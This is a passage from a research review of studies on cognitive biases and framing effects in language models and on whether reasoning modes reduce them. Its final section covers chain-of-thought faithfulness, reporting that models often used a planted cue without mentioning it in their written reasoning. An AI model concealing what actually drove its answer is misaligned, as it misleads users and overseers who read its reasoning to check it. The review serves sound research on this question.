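where the averages are positions on the answer scale, n is the number of possible answers, and k is +1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as the human bias. Suppose that a model chooses the fifth option (40%) on average in the control version and the seventh (60%) after reading the anchor. With k = +1, its score is (7 − 5)/10, or 0.2. Kraishan also reports the size of s without its sign, which measures how much the irrelevant feature matters in either direction.

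The experiment used 12,350 calls to seven models from four families, with ten answers to each version of an item. In every family the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its comparison model, by 0.015 to 0.056. The pooled difference was +0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157). Most models' bias scores averaged between about 0.25 and 0.30, so any general benefit from reasoning is likely to be small.

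The pooled figure doesn't rule out a benefit limited to framing. Only five of the 30 items concern framing, so worsening in other biases could hide an improvement there. Kraishan also tested each bias separately and found that none reliably weakened with more reasoning, but with five framing items, that test could detect only a large, regular trend.

### Whether the framing effect really reversed

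The average framing score was −0.336, and all seven models scored below zero. Kraishan concludes that the models respond to framing in the opposite direction from people, and suggests that heavy training on human preferences may have pushed them past neutrality. But Malberg and colleagues, using the same benchmark, found an average framing score of +0.41 across 20 earlier models.

The difference in sign could come from the scoring. In its simplest form, Malberg and colleagues' score is k × (control − treatment), divided by the larger of the two answers, so it subtracts in the opposite order from Kraishan's. Suppose that a manager rates a project 6 out of 7 when the control version describes it positively, and 4 when the treatment version describes it negatively. With k = +1, the two formulas give

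(6 − 4)/6 = +0.33 for the benchmark

(4 − 6)/6 = −0.33 for Kraishan

The same answers would count as a human framing effect in one study and as a reversed one in the other.

Kraishan says that positive scores always mean an effect in the same direction as in people, so the analysis may have adjusted k to match. If it used the benchmark's k values unchanged, the reversal could be an artefact. Anyone with the released data could check by reading the k values and original answers for the five framing items.

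An error of this kind is possible even though anchoring kept its human direction, with a score of +0.163. The benchmark's full formula can measure an answer's distance from a reference value instead of the answer itself. If that value is the anchor, 87%, then moving from 40% in the control to 60% in the treatment reduces the distance from 47 points to 27. Subtracting the treatment distance from the control distance gives a positive result, as does Kraishan's method of subtracting the control answer from the treatment answer. Anchoring could therefore keep its sign while the signs of other biases were reversed. This is a conjecture about how the benchmark scores anchoring, but it fits the pattern in which only anchoring looks human.

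Loss aversion also changed sign, from +0.33 in the earlier study to −0.586 in Kraishan's. Kraishan suggests that the newer models may be choosing the option with the higher average payoff. The benchmark offers a choice between a sure gain of a and a gamble with even chances of winning λa or losing a, where λ is more than 2. The gamble's average payoff is (λ − 1)a/2, which exceeds the sure gain only if λ is more than 3, so the explanation would not work for any items where λ is 3 or less.

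A sign error would not affect the comparison between reasoning and conversational models, which ignores direction, but it would reverse the meaning of another result. As Claude and GPT-5.1 reasoned more, their signed scores fell slightly further below zero, which Kraishan describes as moving away from the human pattern. If most of the signs are wrong, reasoning was making these models slightly more like people, as expected on the view that reasoning defends a first answer.

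### Requested and actual reasoning

Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many the models actually used. The averages show how misleading the limits would have been:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
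| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within each limit but never came close to the larger ones. The service that passed on the requests converted GPT-5.1's limits into a general level of effort, and all three positive limits produced similarly short reasoning, probably fewer than 100 words. Reasoning couldn't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and both often exceeded the limits. At the 1,024 setting, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 52% of Qwen3's did so.

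GPT-5.1's highest reasoning limit was eight times its lowest positive one, but the model did not reason eight times as much. Kraishan accounted for this by relating bias to the number of tokens each model used. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens.

Claude's result is the most informative because the same model's reasoning ranged from none to several hundred tokens. Its bias changed by +0.003 with each doubling of reasoning tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1 became slightly more biased with reasoning, but its data only compare no reasoning with a little. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were each compared with a related conversational model that has different weights, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

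Even the actual number of tokens is an imperfect measure of deliberation, because a model may write more when an item is difficult or when it repeats itself. Kraishan compares the same items at different settings, which helps account for difficulty but not repetition. The results also don't cover very long reasoning, since the averages for individual items never went much above 3,400 tokens.

Kraishan also tested an instruction aimed specifically at anchoring, which asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Average anchoring fell on all five anchoring items and in five of the seven models, although restating the numbers could have strengthened the anchor by drawing attention to it. The reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect. On the marketing manager's scale, that is 1.5 percentage points of budget, compared with an original anchoring effect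 of about 16 points.

With only five items, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). Kraishan contrasts it with the failure of longer reasoning to reduce anchoring, but one nearly significant result and one null result don't establish that the instruction works better. The instruction takes so little effort to use that it is worth testing on more items. It also differs from the restatement that could remove a framing effect, because repeating "87%" doesn't describe the problem in a different way.

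### Framing problems with a right answer

Reasoning models handled framing better in an earlier and much larger study. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to problems about eight biases. They illustrate framing with a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon has the better record, since 89% of their patients survive, but the second sounds better.

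This task suits reasoning unusually well. Each question contains both kinds of wording, so the model has a reason to convert them to a common form, and doing so reveals a right answer. In the disease problem, the model sees only one wording, and either programme is defensible.

The table shows the percentage of answers that did not display each bias, for conversational models and reasoning models of the same size:

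| Models compared | Framing | Risky gambles | Anchoring | Overattribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 60.2 and 81.8 | 66.4 and 77.4 | 72.3 and 77.6 | 58.2 and 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B | 36.5 and 82.6 | 64.5 and 67.7 | 70.3 and 69.0 | 63.2 and 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.5 and 70.5 | 51.2 and 57.3 | 54.2 and 55.1 | 67.9 and 71.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 70B | 69.7 and 71.7 | 63.5 and 69.3 | 65.0 and 62.4 | 83.7 and 72.6 |

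The reasoning model did better on framing in every pair, and by more than 20 points in three of them. It also did somewhat better on the gambles, which test whether a model turns down a better average payoff to avoid a possible loss, and where a model can calculate that average. Anchoring did not consistently improve. Overattribution, which means blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, got clearly worse in two pairs.

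Across all four pairs, framing shows the largest gains. Knipper and colleagues report no comparable gains for other biases, but that is slightly too strong for QwQ-32B, which also improved by 17 to 19 points on two of them, reading a meaning into ambiguous events and judging people by stereotypes. The conversational model phi-4 reached 82.2% on framing, so reasoning isn't the only way to get a high score.

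The scoring method could favour models that give long answers. Software searched each response for the options and used nearby words to identify which one the model endorsed. An answer unrelated to the question counted as unbiased. If a reasoning model discussed both surgeons at length without clearly choosing, its answer might not have been scored as biased even though it hadn't solved the problem. This seems unlikely to explain a gain of 46 points, but it makes the smaller differences harder to interpret.

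### Stories in which the averages are equal

Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on and off, on stories about a merger, a career change, a championship game and several international disputes. Each story offered a choice between a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, or between options that prevented losses of the same sizes. The options had the same average result, so a model couldn't choose between them by calculating averages.

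Payne gave the certain option a risk score of 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest one 2, then subtracted the average under gain wording from the average under loss wording. The two settings of Claude Sonnet 4 produced these differences:

| Story | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| Championship game | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Maritime crisis | 0.44 | 0.40 |
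| Border dispute | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Border dispute in French | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Trade route | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The average difference, ignoring direction, was 0.57 whether thinking was off or on. The signed average fell from 0.41 to 0.33 with thinking on, mostly because the merger story changed direction. With 25 answers to each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in any one story. Still, none of these results resembles the sharp division that Ge and colleagues found.

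The comparison was also between more and less reasoning, since models with "thinking off" still did some. Payne asked every model for a rationale as well as a decision, and the published examples from conversational models discuss the options before choosing. In their benchmark study, Malberg and colleagues also let conversational models reason freely before picking an answer, and still measured substantial framing effects.

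The gain and loss versions of Payne's stories often differed in more than wording. In the gain version of the championship story, the score is tied, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach whose team is that far behind has good reason to take risks. The stories about disputed territory describe either an occupation that the country must reverse or an opportunity to expand its control. Some of the sensitivity that thinking did not remove may therefore have been reasonable.

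In a dispute over territorial waters, o3 calculated under both wordings that all three options had the same average, so the calculation didn't settle which to choose. After the loss version, it chose a military response on the grounds that negotiating would reward the other country's incursion. After the gain version, it chose to negotiate on the grounds that force added risk without adding expected territory. Payne selected this single pair of answers, but o3 calculated the averages about 85% of the time in the military stories and still showed framing effects of 0.27 and 0.28 in two of them.

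Payne then replaced the stories with bare mathematics, and the framing effects disappeared. But the new prompt also specified a value function, V(Δ) = Δ, so that every unit gained or lost counted equally, and asked for the action with the highest expected value. Since all three actions have an expected value of 0.5, indifference is the only correct answer. The prompt therefore specified how to treat risk, which is what a frame might otherwise influence.

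In a further test, the models had to pick one action even if several were equally good. GPT-4o and o3 chose the action with the certain outcome in every valid answer, whether the starting point was below zero or at zero. So both models broke ties consistently when there was no story, but they may not do the same in a story about lives or territory, where o3 often did not.

### Why the results differ

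The most important difference between the studies is whether calculation can settle the choice. In Ge and colleagues' gambles and the surgeon problem, calculation shows that one option is better, and reasoning models usually find it. Reasoning helps least in Payne's and Kraishan's studies. Payne's stories have no option that calculation favors, and many of Kraishan's items ask for judgments, such as how large a budget should be, for which the scenario gives no formula.

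The studies appear to disagree more because they use different scores. Ge and colleagues measure whether preferences reverse when gains become losses, while Kraishan measures how much an answer changes when an irrelevant detail does. If every item had an option with a better average outcome, a model that always chose it would do well on both measures. Kraishan's main result also combines framing with five other biases, so it can't contradict a finding about gambles alone.

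Differences between models may also matter, though less. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 reasoning tokens per answer in Kraishan's study, and longer reasoning might have changed its answers. All the models in these studies are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The distinction between problems that calculation can settle and problems that it can't should be more likely to hold for newer models than any particular score.

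Memorized problems could also have helped the reasoning models in the gambling study. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers to make this less likely, but their second pair closely resembles a famous choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Models could recognize the type of problem without having seen the exact amounts. The reasoning models evidently didn't copy the usual human answers, since their choices had little in common with people's, but recognizing the problem might have prompted them to calculate.

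Payne wrote new stories to avoid this problem, and the reasoning models were sensitive to the frame in those stories. This fits the idea that familiarity reduces sensitivity, but the stories also had equal averages and different facts, which may explain the result instead. Kraishan's items had been public since 2024. Memorizing them might have made the models' answers more consistent, so memorization is a poor explanation for the lack of improvement there.

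A direct test would put the same gamble into a textbook problem and a newly written story, each worded once as gains and once as losses, with identical final outcomes. In half of the problems one option would have a better average outcome, and in the other half the options would tie. Each model would answer with thinking on and off. If thinking works through memory, it should reduce the framing gap mainly in the textbook versions. If it works through calculation, it should reduce the gap wherever one option has the better average, including in the new stories.

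## Reasoning models on reworded moral cases

A model that compares the average outcomes of gambles can ignore whether they are described as gains or losses. Most moral cases have no outcomes to average, so the model would need another way to keep the wording from affecting its judgment. It is still unclear whether reasoning helps, because most studies changed more than the wording or used cases on which the models' judgments varied little to begin with.

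### Models that prefer to say no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the moral advice of four language models with people's answers to the same dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, none of which is a reasoning model. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the first experiment had 285 participants from a representative American sample. The experiment used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

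In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. They also favoured the answer "no", whichever option it stood for, while people had no such general preference. The news site 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on the call rather than help. A typical model answered "no" to both, which amounts to advice to stay on the call in the first version and to leave it in the second.

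Researchers can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no" by comparing responses to the two versions. Suppose a model recommends helping 30% of the time when the question is about leaving and 70% of the time when it is about staying. On average it recommends helping half the time, so it has no overall preference for inaction, but its preference for "no" produces a framing gap of 40 points. If it recommended helping 30% of the time in both versions, it would favour inaction and have no framing gap.

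Cheung and colleagues found both preferences again in a second experiment, with rewritten dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. They then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both preferences, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. If chatbot training makes a model habitually cautious, reasoning may not remove the habit, because a cautious answer won't necessarily look like an error when the model examines it.

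Some of the sensitivity may have little to do with morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes the preference for "no" to the format of the question rather than to any shift in moral judgment, and describes such effects with a formula:

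P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability that the model picks a given option, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. θ is the model's leaning on the case, and m is how far and in which direction the wording shifts that leaning. s sets how decisive the model is, with smaller values bringing the probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

The formula shows how the framing gap can change while the push from the wording stays the same. With m fixed at 1, it gives:

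| Case | Decisiveness | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced (θ = 0) | Lower (s = 1) | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| Evenly balanced (θ = 0) | Higher (s = 0.5) | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| One-sided (θ = 3) | Lower (s = 1) | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| One-sided (θ = 3) | Higher (s = 0.5) | 100% | 98% | 2 |

If reasoning only made a model more decisive, it would therefore widen the gap between wordings in balanced cases and narrow it in one-sided ones. A researcher who tested mostly one-sided cases could conclude that reasoning makes the model less sensitive to wording, while another who tested balanced cases could conclude the opposite.

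### Ten pairs of paraphrases

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026), Madur compared five models with thinking on and off, using 100 scenarios. Fifteen were trolley problems and similar dilemmas, 25 concerned values such as fairness, loyalty and purity, and ten concerned current controversies such as autonomous weapons. Another 20 formed ten pairs of paraphrases. The remaining 30 were ten cases, each in three versions with different personal details such as nationality, age or criminal history. Madur prompted the models to give a verdict before an explanation, so a model with thinking off probably answered before it wrote any reasons.

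Thinking changed few of the models' majority verdicts, and more often changed the moral theory they named in support. Its effect on consistency was also small:

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts, thinking off | Thinking on | Cases where personal details changed the verdict, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
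| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With thinking off, the five models gave different verdicts on only two of their 50 pairs, so thinking could have raised the overall rate of matching verdicts from 96% to 100% at most. Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen already had perfect scores, which thinking could not improve. Claude and DeepSeek each dropped from ten matching pairs to nine with thinking on, but a difference of one pair could easily be chance.

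Ten pairs are also too few to show that a model is consistent. A model that contradicted itself on 10% of all paraphrases would still have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of matching on all ten, and at 20% the chance would be about 11%. Madur rejects the hypothesis that paraphrasing changes verdicts non-trivially, but these results don't rule out a rate of contradiction high enough to matter to anyone relying on the model's advice.

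If the true rate of contradiction is 4%, an experiment that could reliably detect a remedy that halves it would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

pairs in each mode, assuming separate pairs for the two modes. Using the same pairs in both would reduce the number, but not to ten.

The models may also have been so consistent because most cases were easy for them. With thinking off, all five gave the same majority verdict in 79 of the 100 scenarios. In a one-sided case like those in the table of Huang's formula, the wording can shift a model's leaning without changing its verdict. A more sensitive test would use cases on which a model is nearly evenly split and record how often it gives each answer under each wording, not just the majority of three answers.

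The results on personal details look more encouraging, but they rest on few cases. DeepSeek's rate of inconsistency fell from 0.30 to 0.10, or from three cases to one, and Madur concludes that turning thinking on is a defensible default where fairness matters. Across all five models, the total fell from nine cases out of 50 to five. Even if thinking fixed four cases and spoiled none, a sign test gives p = 0.125, the probability that four coin tosses would all land the same way. These versions also changed facts about the people involved. Nationality should usually make no difference to the judgment, but a person's age or criminal history sometimes can.

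The models wrote very different amounts of reasoning. Claude used 33 tokens, or about 25 words, so its results show the effect of adding only a sentence or so of thought. Gemini had no setting that turned thinking off completely, so Madur compared minimal thinking with slightly more. Qwen wrote 80 times as much as Claude, which makes it the best test of long deliberation, but its answers already matched on every pair without thinking, so thinking could not make them more consistent.

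Thinking may have brought the models' verdicts closer together. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed with thinking off, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with thinking on. Some rise was likely even if thinking had no effect, because Madur chose these scenarios for their disagreement with thinking off, and some of that disagreement would be chance. Four of the 79 scenarios that were unanimous with thinking off also stopped being unanimous. Agreement between models doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, since all five could agree under each wording and still change their verdict when the wording changed.

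### Emotional stories and moral instructions

Emotional stories are a stronger test than paraphrases. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, added them to cases decided by explicit rules. In one scenario, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. One version adds a vivid account of the applicant's insecure housing and personal danger. A control version adds a passage of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. Neither passage changes the correct decision, which is to refuse.

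Across nine scenarios and eight models, the stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.4). In a smaller extension with two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the change was −1.4 points (−9.3 to 6.5). The main experiment showed no detectable framing effect for reasoning to remove, and the interval for the reasoning models is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

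DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought look like the correction that dual-process theory describes. Whenever the prompt contained an emotional story, the model wrote that the story was irrelevant before applying the rules. But models that wrote no such chain gave equally steady judgments, so this step was apparently unnecessary.

The rules may explain why the decisions changed so little. Checking 672 against 680 is more like choosing the surgeon with the better record than deciding whether a lie was wrong. Chun and Elkins also tried three scenarios with vaguer criteria, and the stories shifted decisions by 2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The largest shift, 8.2 points (−1.5 to 17.9), came when the model had to judge whether a student had made substantial progress. Neither result clearly differs from zero, but if emotional language does influence these models, it probably does so where the rules leave room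 for judgment.

A model's answers can also stay the same because it ignores changes that should matter. Chun and Elkins checked for this by altering the deciding fact, for example raising the credit score to 700. The models gave the right answer to 82% of these altered cases, but to only 44% and 55% in two scenarios about academic appeals. It is therefore less impressive that emotional stories didn't change their answers in those two scenarios.

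Instructions can move verdicts much further. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), Ding, Jiang and colleagues gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, and told the models to answer as ethics experts guided by a particular philosophy. Models pulled the lever 82% of the time when told to follow utilitarianism, 66% when given no philosophy, and 31% when told to put family loyalty first.

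An instruction to put family first changes the standard the model is supposed to apply, so that 51-point range is not a framing effect in the usual sense. A model that gave the same answers throughout would have failed to follow the instruction. The figures still suggest that when a prompt asks for a verdict from a named moral point of view, the prompt may largely decide the answer.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each pulled the lever 7 percentage points more often. The margin of error is about 8 points, because each model answered each combination of case and instruction only once, giving at most 270 answers per setting. Ding and colleagues suggest that reasoning may reinforce simplistic moral rules, partly because reasoning models sometimes departed from the majority of public votes. But a popular vote is a weak standard for moral correctness. Even if the increase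 in lever-pulling is real, neither it nor the comparison with public votes shows whether reasoning makes a model more or less sensitive to wording.

### Asking for the same outcome in opposite ways

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that extends the work of Cheung and colleagues to 218 pairs of cases. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is there. In one version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

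| "Have your friend do it?" | "Stop your friend?" | What the two answers share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly |
| No | Yes | The deer lives on in pain |
| No | No | The driver does nothing |
| Yes | Yes | The driver intervenes |

A model that answers "no" both times favors inaction each time, but its recommendation for the deer depends on the version. Lee and colleagues count only the first two patterns as consistent. Answers chosen by coin toss would be consistent half the time.

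These cases avoid the ceiling in Madur's experiment. Lee and colleagues kept a case only if a model gave conflicting answers about the right outcome when playing five kinds of moral philosopher, so most of the cases are hard. The selection also exaggerates how often models prefer inaction. Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 30% of the selected pairs, compared with about 17% of pairs drawn at random from all the pairs Lee and colleagues wrote.

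They then tried four ways of making the models think, and compared them with answers given at once. The last column is the framing gap, which here is the share of pairs with two "no" answers minus the share with two "yes" answers:

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% | 24 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% | 0 |
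| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% | 10 |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% | 35 |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% | 55 |

Thinking step by step reduced the framing gap from 24 points to zero, but the recommended outcome still changed between versions in 28% of pairs, down from 36%. The gap disappeared because models now erred equally often in both directions. The gap alone overstates how much reasoning reduced sensitivity to wording, since the share of pairs with changed outcomes fell by less than a quarter.

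Reasoning also made some consistent pairs inconsistent, which offset part of the improvement. Of 517 pairs in which a model had said "no" twice, 270 became consistent when it thought step by step, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to "yes" twice. Those 270 are about 15% of all pairs, but overall consistency rose by only 8 percentage points, so reasoning must have made at least 130 or so consistent pairs inconsistent, about one for every two of the 270. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

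The models that gained most had been among the least consistent. Gemma-3-12B rose from 44% to 67%, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 84% to 75%. More reasoning may not help a model that already does well on such cases.

In one of Llama-3.1-70B's successes, step-by-step reasoning made its answers to two versions of a case consistent. A doctor discovers that a colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients for free. In one version, the choice is whether to submit a report, and in the other, whether to withdraw a report that is about to go in. When the model answered at once, it answered "no" to both, so the colleague would continue in one version and face an investigation in the other. When it reasoned step by step, it considered the harm to the patients in both versions, then answered "no" to submitting the report and "yes" to withdrawing it.

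Both instructions that required a tentative answer first made the models less consistent, even though one had the model argue against itself and the other had it imagine the missing version. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model commits to an early "no" and then rationalizes it, which is what we would expect if reasoning defends the first answer. But models may instead find the case for caution more persuasive, so that arguing for the opposite changes a tentative "yes" to "no" more often than the reverse. The tentative answers would show which explanation is right.

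The benchmark also cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. Questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would separate them.

Saying "no" to both versions isn't necessarily a mistake either. The two versions have the same possible outcomes, but they differ in who has already decided what. Someone might reasonably refuse to ask a friend to kill an animal and also refuse to interfere with a friend who has decided to do it. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, which is a moral view rather than a misreading. The results are therefore better evidence about how reasoning changes a preference for inaction than about whether it corrects errors.

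### When reasoning changes the verdict but not the effect of wording

Suppose that, with thinking off, a model rates a patient's responsibility for an illness at 3.2 out of 5 under one wording and 2.2 under another. With thinking on, both ratings rise by 0.7 points, to 3.9 and 2.9. The model now judges the patient more harshly, but the wording still makes a difference of one point.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found a shift of this kind. They gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or eaten badly. Seven of the models answered with thinking on and off, and in five of these, thinking raised the ratings of how responsible that patient was. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average increase was more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

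The same models still mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random, whether thinking was on or off. Among people who had judged the same cases in an earlier study, 68% gave it to the patient with no harmful habit. Thinking brought the models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's, but not their decisions. This finding concerns which moral views the models apply. It doesn't measure their sensitivity to wording, because a model could apply either view consistently under every wording.

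Hosseini and colleagues do report one apparent effect of wording. Models were much less willing to say that not getting the kidney was the patient's own "fault" than to say that the patient was "responsible" for it, while people showed no comparable difference. Reasoning models shared this reluctance. However, the two questions came from different sets of cases and used different scales. "Fault" also implies blame more strongly than "responsible", so a careful speaker might accept "responsible" and reject "fault".

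In another check, Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with phrases such as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". The models still preferred random allocation, which suggests that their preference does not depend on how the option is phrased.

They also varied whether the patient could have known about the risk, a fact that may matter morally. Models held patients much less responsible when the patients had no access to this information, whereas people's ratings hardly changed. Many ethicists would say the models were right to be more sensitive to this fact. A good test of sensitivity to wording should therefore include some cases where the facts change and the answer ought to change too, as Chun and Elkins did with the credit score.

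### Comparisons with people

Only two of these studies fully compare models with people on the same cases, and neither shows whether reasoning changes a model's sensitivity to equivalent wordings:

| Study | Did people judge the same cases? | Comparison of reasoning | What changed between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | Yes | None of the models was a reasoning model | Yes/no wording |
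| Madur | No | Thinking on and off in five models | Paraphrases and personal details |
| Chun and Elkins | No | Two reasoning models tested separately | Emotional stories |
| Ding and colleagues | They voted on the cases, without the instructions | Some models with reasoning on and off | Philosophical instructions |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Instructions to think before answering | Whether the agent starts or stops an action |
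| Hosseini and colleagues | Yes, on the kidney cases | Thinking on and off in seven models | Facts about the patient, and some wordings |

Chun and Elkins say that human framing effects are roughly a hundred times larger than those they found in models. The human figures come from other experiments, including studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Nobody has given people the nine scenarios the models judged. Wording might barely affect people either when the cutoff is 680 and the score is 672, so the true difference could be much smaller.

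Running the dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues on current models with thinking on and off would fill much of this gap. Cheung and colleagues already collected people's answers to both wordings, and their design separates a preference for inaction from a preference for "no". The test would also be cheap, since Madur's experiment of 3,000 model calls cost about $30.

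## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its verdict

Most of the experiments above recorded a model's verdicts with and without reasoning, but did not test whether the written reasoning led to the verdict. A model could work towards an answer as it writes, or settle on the answer first and write a justification for it. Researchers call reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer.

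Faithful reasoning need not make a verdict independent of the wording. In the disease problem, four combinations are possible:

| | Verdict changes with the wording | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reasoning | The model writes about whichever outcome the wording mentions, and that outcome decides its choice | The model lists survivors and deaths under both wordings and chooses from the list |
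| Unfaithful reasoning | The word "die" pushes the model towards the gamble, but it cites fairness | A habit of caution makes the model choose the certain programme every time, but it cites respect for life |

Written reasoning could stabilize a model's verdict even if the stated reasons didn't produce it. If a model became cautious whenever it wrote at length, turning on reasoning would close the framing gap, whatever reasons it gave. So evidence about whether reasoning is faithful or post hoc doesn't show whether it makes verdicts less sensitive to wording.

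### Removing, editing and reading the text

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small conversational models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind, which is close to morality, was about whether an action such as "telling on people" is socially acceptable. They compared the models' accuracy with and without a chain of thought. Then, for 50 correct answers from each model on each kind of question, they either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it to imply the opposite answer.

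| Task | Average change in accuracy with reasoning | Answers that changed when the reasoning was missing | Answers that changed when the reasoning was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | +1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | +10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | +9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |

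On social acceptability, removing the models' reasoning changed at most one of 50 answers. Yet misleading reasoning changed between five and 19 of the same 50, so the written reasoning could still affect the verdict even when the model didn't need it to reach one. A frame that prompted a one-sided argument might therefore change a verdict that the model could have reached without reasoning.

Each comparison has limits. A model that gives the same answer without its reasoning may still have used the reasoning when it was there. If removing the text makes the model guess between two options, it will still give its original answer half the time, so the test understates how many answers depended on the reasoning. Editing has a different problem, because the edited argument is no longer the model's own. Users would want a model to ignore a planted mistake, even though doing so makes it unfaithful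 to the text.

Another approach is to add a cue that should not matter, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. Researchers confirm that the cue changes the model's answers, then check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. This test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found, according to Jo's *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), that such cues changed answers but the explanations never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models. Jo reports that when these models had demonstrably used a cue, they acknowledged it only 25% to 39% of the time, while Cox and colleagues put the figure below 20%. The two summaries may draw on different parts of the results, but both imply that the models usually didn't mention the cue.

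The wording of a framed case is a cue of this kind. A model that chooses the gamble because the case describes the outcomes as deaths may well not write that the wording influenced it. The written reasoning could still have affected the answer, because the wording may have determined which considerations the model wrote down, and those considerations may then have determined the answer.

Reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for these tests. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's moral judgment of an illustrated scene, with an explanation that was either sound or contained a planted error. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 39% of those that left out an important step, and about 16% of the sound ones. An unmentioned cue is also an omission, and readers who don't know about the cue have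 even less reason to notice that it's missing.

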